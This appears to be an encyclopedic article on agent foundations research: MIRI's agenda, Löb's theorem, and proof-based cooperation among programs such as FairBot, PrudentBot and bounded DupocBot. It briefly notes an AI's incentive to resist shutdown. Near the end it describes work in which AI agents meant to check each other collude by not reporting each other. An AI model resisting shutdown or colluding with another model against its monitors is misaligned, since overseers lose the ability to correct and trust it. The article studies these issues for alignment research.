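# Checkable technical results of agent foundations research and what they were later used for

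## What agent foundations research is, and how its results can be checked

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, which are reasoners that have definite beliefs and goals and are themselves computations inside the world they reason about. Researchers pursue it because it bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what their designers intend. Much of the work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The research has mostly consisted of theorems, algorithms and counterexamples in logic, probability and game theory.

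Standard models of a rational agent put the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating him. A real machine is part of its environment. Its actions can alter the hardware it runs on, other programs may be predicting it, and any model it has of the world must fit inside a small part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, surveyed the obstacles this creates for a formal account of good reasoning.

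### Origins of the programme

MIRI was founded in 2000. For its first four years it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and from 2006 it spent most of its effort on public outreach. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced a turn to mathematics. It divided the open questions about safe AI into "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and "math problems", which people could already state precisely. MIRI chose the math problems partly because a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a precisely stated problem, and may want to work on it without sharing MIRI's view that it matters to society. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

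Five workshops followed that year. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers took part, mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. The April workshop made the most progress on Paul Christiano's work on how a probabilistic logic can describe its own truth, Patrick LaVictoire's on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and Benya Fallenstein's on trust in self-modifying systems. Outside researchers were less receptive than the Gowers anecdote suggests. MIRI reported that perhaps the most common complaint from the leading researchers it hoped to attract was that the work was not formal enough or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading.

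*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the founding document, set out the open problems as a technical agenda in December 2014. MIRI gave the paper its current title in July 2016 to distinguish it from a parallel agenda on machine-learning systems, according to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI expected to spend about half its time on that parallel agenda, as it announced in *New paper* (2016).

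### The problems

Logical uncertainty is the easiest of the problems to state. Probability theory explains how to revise a belief about a coin toss given new evidence, but it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. A statement can never be more probable than anything it implies, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who has not computed the digit would sensibly put the chance near 10%, and the problem is to find the rules that should govern such estimates.

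Agents that model copies of themselves, or one another, raise a different problem. A deterministic program takes exactly one action, but to choose well it has to consider what would happen if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein argued that no existing theory satisfactorily defined such hypotheticals. Their example is a program that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Neither program can physically affect the other, but both must make the same move, so an analysis that varies one program's move while holding the other's fixed considers outcomes that cannot occur. The problem is harder if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or behaves identically only 98% of the time.

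The problem of trust in successors arises when a program designs, or rewrites itself into, something more capable. The program cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more capable. It has to rely on a general argument that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons in much the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in formal logic this inference leads to inconsistency, for reasons closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and they call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

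The shutdown problem arises because a machine can seldom achieve its goal once someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to prevent this. The task is to write down preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a partial solution, "utility indifference", when the agenda was written. The agenda also covered how a machine could learn human values, though Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that part of this topic still belonged to philosophy.

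### Why ideal agents came first

None of these problems depends on how engineers build the machine, and MIRI intended this. In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, the institute explained that it looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler. Suppose a programmer wants a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond. Programmers do know how to use that much computing power to earn a high score from a sealed, indestructible box that hands out scores. The machine treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that have predicted wrongly, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes the actions with the best predicted scores. The same method fails for diamond because each hypothesis is an opaque program that outputs predicted observations, and nothing in it marks where the carbon atoms are. Programmers lack a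 concept they need to solve this, so a faster computer would not help.

MIRI's favorite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a backward search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can carry out the full search, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1996, relied on shortcuts. But its programmers knew what the shortcuts were approximating. On this view, an ideal solution is useful for the concepts it supplies, even if nobody will ever run it.

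The analogy is weaker than it looks because the rules of chess defined winning long before Shannon, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory and that work started early may prove irrelevant, but they thought the risk of not preparing was larger.

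### Validity and relevance

Critics object that the claims of agent foundations cannot be tested, because the field studies reasoners that nobody can build and, after more than a decade, has produced no predictions about existing AI systems that could turn out wrong. Altair, a practitioner, acknowledges in *Agent foundations* that the field's methods are almost exclusively mathematical even though agents exist in the real world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's broader forecasts about superintelligent AI, arguing that a theory with no testable consequences for earlier systems is for practical purposes unfalsifiable.

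The objection can apply to the claim that these problems matter for real AI, but not to the proofs. A competent outsider can check line by line whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, without running an experiment or having an opinion about the future of AI. Even a reader who finds the problems urgent has no reason to be lenient with a doubtful proof. But a proof can't show whether its assumptions describe any machine that people will build, or whether knowing the theorem would make that machine safer, so someone can accept every theorem in the field and still think the programme is a waste of talent.

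Relevance is also hard to define, because proponents have meant different things by it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four separate arguments and judged that advocates had often left it unclear which one they were making. The most modest is that the research helps explain some safety topics. A stronger one, which MIRI's staff called "deconfusion", is that people cannot align advanced AI while they remain confused about what agents are. The third, stronger still, is the hope for a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from the ground up. The most ambitious is the hope for a theory that predicts the behaviour of any advanced AI, including neural networks whose workings their own makers do not understand. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between building and predicting to the difference between "there exists"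 and "for all". A theorem about one carefully specified program may therefore support the hope of building a safe agent without helping anyone predict what a trained network will do.

In *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a commenter defends the field against the charge of irrelevance by arguing that nearly all empirical safety work has the same problem, since nobody knows whether findings about present systems will hold for much more capable ones. This may well be right, and it shows that the critics' standard is demanding, but it isn't evidence that any particular theorem matters.

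### What to ask of a result

Confidence in a theorem depends first on who has checked it. The author's own confidence is the weakest assurance. Referees add some, though they rarely verify every line of a long proof, and an independent proof by a different route adds much more. The strongest check comes from a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Some of the field's work has been checked this way. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the theory of proof-based cooperation in the proof assistant Lean 4. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim made in English.

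It also matters whether anyone stated the problem before it was solved, because a researcher who chooses the problem after finding the answer cannot fail. For logical uncertainty, the problem came first. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the difficulty to I. J. Good in 1950, the demand for consistency in the limit to Haim Gaifman in 1964, and the demand for sensible odds on unknown digits to Leonard Savage in 1967. Proposals could fail to meet these demands, and at least one did. Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences in 2013, and the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate it. By contrast, the Löbian obstacle and partial solutions to it were made public together, because Yudkowsky brought a draft on the problem to the April 2013 workshop and rewrote it heavily in light of progress made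 there.

The remaining questions are whether other theory builds on the result, and whether anyone has trained, tested or run a learned system with it. "Use" can mean very different things, which an invented theorem can illustrate: any warehouse robot with a certain kind of timer will always stop on request. A survey of robot safety that lists the theorem but bases no argument on it has *cited* it. An engineer who gives her robots a timer of a different design after reading the theorem has *borrowed the idea*, but the theorem does not apply to her robots because they do not meet its conditions. A mathematician who relies on the theorem at one step in proving that whole fleets of such robots will stop has *used the theorem in another proof*, and her proof fails if the theorem is false. A company that puts the exact timer described in the theorem into robots that carry parcels has *implemented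 it in a running system*.

A running system need not be a learned one. Soares and Fallenstein mention that Mihály Bárász and colleagues wrote their cooperating programs in the language Haskell, and these programs run without any training. Whether a result changed machine-learning practice, meaning how people train, evaluate and run learned systems, is a narrower test, and it requires asking what people would have done without the result. If the parcel company would have fitted the same timer anyway because a regulator required one, the theorem did not affect that decision.

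### Formal background

Several of the results rest on the same few pieces of mathematics.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. Sentences of PA are only about numbers, but logicians can code other things as numbers. If 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 for "=", the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these entries as exponents of successive primes turns the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can also be coded as a number, and PA can express the mechanical calculation that checks whether a given number encodes a valid proof. The run of a program that halts can be coded in the same way, because it is a finite list of machine states. The statement "Program A outputs 'cooperate'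 when its input is the code of program B" can therefore be coded as a sentence of arithmetic, and PA may be able to prove it.

Levine stresses the difference between PA ⊢ φ and □φ, which are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ φ is a statement made from outside PA that a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence inside PA stating that some number encodes a proof of φ. PA can use □φ in its own proofs, but it cannot in general infer φ from □φ. Löb's theorem establishes exactly when PA can prove that □φ implies φ.

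A function is computable if some program halts with the right value on every input. It is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value for each input, even if we can't tell how long that will take. The standard example is whether a given program ever halts. A second program can guess "no", start running the given program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, even though Alan Turing proved that no program can compute the answer in every case.

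A Bayesian prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner starts from before seeing evidence. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a prior over all programs, in which shorter programs count for more. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets weight 2^(−l(p)), and the probability of a string of data x is, up to a constant factor,

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

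A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so while both fit the data the shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Learning consists of dropping each program once its output disagrees with what has happened. Wyeth and Hutter also write the prior as a weighted sum of probability distributions, ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x), and this form yields a guarantee in two lines. Since no term of the sum is negative, ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms,

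−log ξ(x) ≤ −log νᵢ(x) + log(1/wᵢ).

The left side measures the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, and the first term on the right measures the total error of a rival predictor νᵢ. The last term does not grow with the data, so the total error of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of νᵢ by at most a fixed amount.

However, ξ is not computable. One can run all programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one that produces x, but one never learns how much weight is still to come. The prior also leaves out some environments. In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an ideal agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it treats as possible, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI itself or another AIXI.

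The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With one common choice of payoffs (the row player's first), it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who follow this argument therefore end with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The argument assumes that neither player's choice depends on what the other is going to do. That is reasonable for two people in separate rooms, but it can fail for two programs that read each other's source code before they move.

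## Cooperation by proof: the FairBot theorem

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested studying games between players who wear their Gödel numbers, which encode a program's full text, on their foreheads. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) turned this suggestion into an imaginary tournament of programs that read each other's code and then play the game once. If both programs use the obvious strategy of simulating the opponent before choosing a move, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever moves.

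Howard avoided this problem with a program called MIRROR, which compares texts instead of predicting moves. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once, with the payoffs given above. Each defector earns 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR earns 2 points against each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

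Such a program can't simply contain a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard avoided this problem with a standard trick from logic. His program stores its instructions once, as quoted data, and checks that the opponent's text consists of those instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. His appendix gives a version in BASIC. Preston McAfee had reached the same result independently in 1984.

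Tennenholtz (2004) developed the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*, with software agents that trade on the internet in mind. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. Two copies of Howard's program, later called CliqueBot, are an example, because a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. Tennenholtz showed that the same method works in any finite game. All players submit the same program, which plays an agreed outcome if every text matches and otherwise punishes whoever deviated. The agreement is stable if each player gets at least as much as the others could limit them to by punishing them.

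In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point. Mutual cooperation meets it, but so does a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. The first player then averages 1 point and the second 2.5. The theorem establishes which outcomes can be stable, but it gives no reason to expect the fair one.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Howard pointed out that anyone can add a few spaces to a line of his program and get a different program that recognises only its own copies, so the two versions defect against each other. The economist Mikio Nakayama later proposed a program that recognises similar programs as kin. Oesterheld thought CliqueBot's equilibrium unlikely to occur in practice, and in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) had programs simulate each other instead. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted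 a program that could work out whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate, so theirs looks for a proof.

### Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel had built a sentence of arithmetic that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own provability. It might be provable and so true, or unprovable and so false, and neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that Henkin's sentence is provable. A referee suggested the more general form that now carries his name:

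If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can thus prove that □φ implies φ only when it also proves φ. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's proof resembles a paradox in ordinary language that he described at the end of his paper. Let A be any claim, and consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so A is true. This shows that if the sentence is true, so is A, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and so is A. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* runs the argument with "I am Santa Claus" as A. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because PA has a formula for "provable" but none for "true", and the proof can go from "provable" to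 "true" only where the theorem assumes that step.

The formal proof needs three facts about provability:

- If PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable.
- PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- PA proves □ψ → □□ψ for every sentence ψ.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself in the way the paradox does, which Gödel's methods supply:

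PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

The next step is an argument inside PA that assumes □L. Under this assumption L is provable, so the implication □L → φ is provable. By the third fact □L is provable too, and together these make φ provable. PA therefore proves □L → □φ. Combined with the theorem's hypothesis, □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ. That is what L states, so PA proves L. By the first fact PA then proves □L, and from □L and □L → φ it proves φ.

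Bailitis notes that the proof is short and mechanical once these facts are granted, and that it also goes through in the proof assistant Coq. Most of the technical work is showing that the facts hold for a particular formula for "provable". MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that so many of the institute's papers cite Löb's 1955 theorem because it covers the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

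### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does. This seems circular, and mutual defection looks at least as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". If PA has a proof of A, the second program's search finds it and the program cooperates. That is a plain fact about how the program works, which PA can verify by inspecting the code. The same holds with the programs exchanged, so

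PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A.

Now let M be "both cooperate", that is, A and B together. Any proof of M yields a proof of A and a proof of B. PA can therefore reason that if M is provable, A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate, which is what M states:

PA ⊢ □M → M.

This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves M. The proofs that the two programs search for therefore exist, so both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission.

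The argument doesn't trace the regress, because it uses only the conditional claim that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. Löb's theorem can lead to defection just as well, depending on which action the programs require a proof for. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then two copies of it defect against each other. The proof is the argument above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout.

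FairBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some program X. By FairBot's definition, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences about what programs do, then X does cooperate.

If the opponent X reaches its decision in finite time, PA only needs to be consistent, which is a weaker condition than soundness. PA can verify any finite computation step by step, so if X defected, PA would prove that it defected. PA would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that X cooperates. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent or sound, but Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving either, so the assurance has to come from outside PA.

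It follows that two FairBots are a program equilibrium, in which each earns 2. If one player switches to another program and FairBot still cooperates, the new program must also be cooperating, so it earns 2. If FairBot defects, the new program earns at most 1. More than a decade later, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derived its program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, explicitly assuming soundness.

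### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 points where it could safely have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is a stronger theory that adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent.

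CooperateBot fails the check on DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot should pass because it defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. A version of PrudentBot that used PA for both checks would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

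With the payoffs used above, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program in every column. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer any readers who still think FairBot's generosity towards a trusting partner is a virtue. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost never does, so one can describe a person with a cold as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot. Nobody concludes that the person should infect his friends to repay the virus. The example works because nobody cares what happens to a virus. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge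 that if the other side's welfare matters, it belongs in the payoffs, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Modal agents, and a match worked by hand

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against that agent and against some fixed, simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave alike.

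The logic of such statements is Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which adds the symbol □ to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". *A primer on provability logic* explains why GL is convenient. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so questions about PA's proofs can be answered in a much simpler language. Unlike PA, GL has a procedure that decides whether any given formula is provable. In the worst case this takes a great deal of computation, since the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the formulas for these matches are short.

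One can find the result of a match by working out which statements are true at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there, even □(0 = 1). In a modal agent's definition, every reference to another program's move is inside a box, so each level can be calculated from the levels below it. Once a boxed statement becomes false, it stays false at all higher levels, so each one changes at most once and the values eventually stop changing. Given that PA is sound, the final values give the programs' actual moves.

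Take FairBot against PrudentBot. Three statements are needed:

- f, "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", is equivalent to □(0 = 1), because only a contradiction would yield a proof that DefectBot cooperates.
- a, "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", is equivalent to □b.
- b, "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", is equivalent to □a and □(Con → not f), where Con states that PA is consistent, in other words that □(0 = 1) is false.

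The second box in the last line represents the check made in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from Con. The table also includes the faulty version of PrudentBot that makes both checks in PA, so its condition has □(not f) in place of □(Con → not f).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
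| a: FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| b: PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with faulty PrudentBot | true | true | false | false |
| Faulty PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | false | false | false |

At level 0, f is true and Con is false, so Con → not f is true. The proper PrudentBot's check therefore holds from level 1 onwards, and the two programs cooperate. The faulty version requires "not f" by itself, which is false at level 0, so its box is false from level 1 onwards. It stops cooperating at level 1, and as a result FairBot stops at level 2.

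Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes such matches and used it to check the paper's examples. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the program as efficient. It is a working implementation of the theory, but it calculates what the ideal agents would do instead of searching for proofs as they do.

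PrudentBot does well in the table of payoffs, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The problem persists among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against PrudentBot. They also describe a series of increasingly slow variants of FairBot, and state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest ones, though they only outline the proof.

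PrudentBot has to use a third program, however, because an agent that checks only how its opponent behaves towards it cannot both provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

### Objections

FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs before it can conclude that none exists, so no computer can run it. LaVictoire and colleagues accept that their agents are intractable and treat them as consulting an oracle that reports what is provable. They call this a conceptual simplification because logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In 2014 they were claiming that a limited version could be worked out, and Andrew Critch later proved a theorem for programs with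 a limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues conceded that even the limited versions might take intractably long to compute.

Two FairBots can also cooperate when they search for proofs in different formal systems. The systems need only share a core that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can verify that both systems contain it. If the systems had to be the same, FairBot would have a milder form of CliqueBot's problem. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperating with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

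The programs still cooperate in that case, but a FairBot that relies on the system with the false axiom can be exploited. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. The system with the false axiom proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent actually defects and FairBot gets 0 points. The opponent also limits how flexible FairBot can be about formal systems, because FairBot defects against any program that cooperates but cannot be proved to do so.

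A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of the preprint, on the web forum LessWrong, doubted that such cooperation would last in an evolving population. The payoffs support this doubt. Among PrudentBots, a FairBot earns the same 2 points as everyone else, so FairBots can spread by chance. Among FairBots, CooperateBots can spread in the same way, and once there are enough of them a DefectBot does better than anyone. The commenter expected the process to end in mutual defection, with odds that depend on how programs mutate. The theorem still holds, because it establishes only that no single player gains by switching, but an equilibrium of this kind need not be stable against changes that leave a player's payoff unchanged.

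The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome for two similar programs to agree on, but many other games have several, which the players rank differently. Barasz and colleagues list this case among their open problems, because the natural counterparts of FairBot turn such a game into a bargaining problem without solving it.

The hardest assumption to defend is that players can read each other's source code at all. Another commenter on LaVictoire's announcement observed that most real cooperation depends on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and that reliable access to a stranger's source code is rare. LaVictoire and colleagues agree that such access would be unusual even between artificial agents, but they defend it as a limiting case, because agents that interact usually know something about each other, which standard game theory often ignores. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their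 theorems show that a better approach to decisions is possible, but not that it is practical. They did not think the results carried over straightforwardly even to governments and corporations, the closest analogues they could name.

The reply that full transparency is a limiting case depends on a theory of partial transparency, which the 2014 paper does not provide. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They note that one AI system may be able to query another without seeing its weights, or may know only that both come from the same company. In their main application, cooperation is dangerous because the agents are supposed to check one another's work, and "mutual cooperation" means that neither reports the other.

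## Proofs of limited length and the machine-checked version

FairBot may have to search forever, so no computer can run it. Bounded FairBot, which later papers call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches only the proofs of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. This program always halts, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer settles what it does, because the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that one exists within k characters.

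Two copies of the program cooperate if k is large enough. Most people expect them to defect, because each waits for a proof about the other and both searches seem bound to run out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reported putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reported that roughly 95% of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

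### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

Critch measures proofs in characters because a three-line proof is not short if its first line would fill every computer on Earth. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. The theorem is:

If ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold k̂, ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

Here ⊢ refers to the proof system the programs use, and f(k) is the length limit. The system must be able to express every computable function and must allow abbreviations within proofs. It must also write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does, so that a trillion takes 40 digits. Finally, if a statement has a proof of length n, the system must be able to prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists, for some computable function E. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than E(n) does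 when n is proportional to log k. If E(n) is proportional to n, then f(k) = k is more than enough.

The proof follows Löb's original argument while keeping track of lengths. Take f(k) = k and suppose that checking costs are proportional to length. The system can then construct a self-referring sentence L(k) that is equivalent to

□_√k L(k) → p(k).

Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. By checking that proof, the system can produce a second proof that the first one exists, and the second proof's length is some multiple of √k. The two proofs and the definition of L(k) together yield a proof of p(k). Its length is a multiple of √k plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k for large k, so the theorem's hypothesis gives p(k). Therefore, if L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, p(k) holds, which is what L(k) states.

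The system has proved L(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length N. A proof for one particular k needs only an extra line that substitutes the number, which adds about log k characters. When k is a trillion, √k is a million and the number itself takes 40 characters, so the proof fits if N is not too large. L(k) therefore has a proof of at most √k characters, and p(k) follows. The threshold arises because N stays fixed while the limit of √k characters grows with k.

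Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates. The system can verify this from the code, so the theorem's hypothesis holds and the programs cooperate for every k above the threshold.

Critch proved the same result for any two programs, even if they are not copies of each other, that cooperate whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists within their length limit. Each limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. The two programs can have different limits and be written in different programming languages, whereas two versions of CliqueBot written in different languages would defect against each other.

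Critch also saw a problem here for causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither printout can affect the other, so a causal analysis recommends printing "defect". But no program can print "defect" while a DupocBot opposite it prints "cooperate", so the outcome that makes defection look attractive cannot occur.

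### The unknown threshold

Critch did not calculate k̂ or prove a bound on the work needed to check a proof in any particular system. He argued from known ways of coding formulas that this work should be proportional to the proof's length in realistic systems. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the theorem in 2019, and the 2022 paper assumed that the work is proportional to length.

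The first open problem in Levine's survey is how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might need, given a proof of its hypothesis that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". For bounded FairBots, Levine asks for an explicit k̂ in a specific system and proposes two steps. The first is to "establish the internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. This appears to mean showing that the system itself can prove that one function of k eventually exceeds another, wherever Critch's proof relies on this. The second is to use "the repaired cooperation argument", though Levine's statement of the problem does not explain what was wrong with the earlier argument or what the repair was. He also suggests an experiment that could come first, which is to run bounded proof search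 in a weak system for two given programs and tabulate the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The programs in the 2022 paper try every string in alphabetical order, which could put even a modest threshold out of reach, since Python's 100 printable characters form 10²⁰ strings of length ten. The theorem does not depend on the order, and Critch and colleagues point out that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if the search started with the known proof of cooperation. They acknowledge that tuning a search to one kind of opponent makes it faster but less effective with an unfamiliar one.

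### Ten open problems

Much of the 2022 paper concerns DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, just as two copies of the version without a limit do, even though CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Even against the simple DefectBot, CupodBot's choice depends on k. It cooperates when k is 10, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, but finds a proof and defects when k is a billion.

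The paper lists ten open problems. Three ask for the outcome of a match:

- DupocBot against CupodBot, where Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, written (D, C).
- CupodBot against CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.
- DupocBot against DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection.

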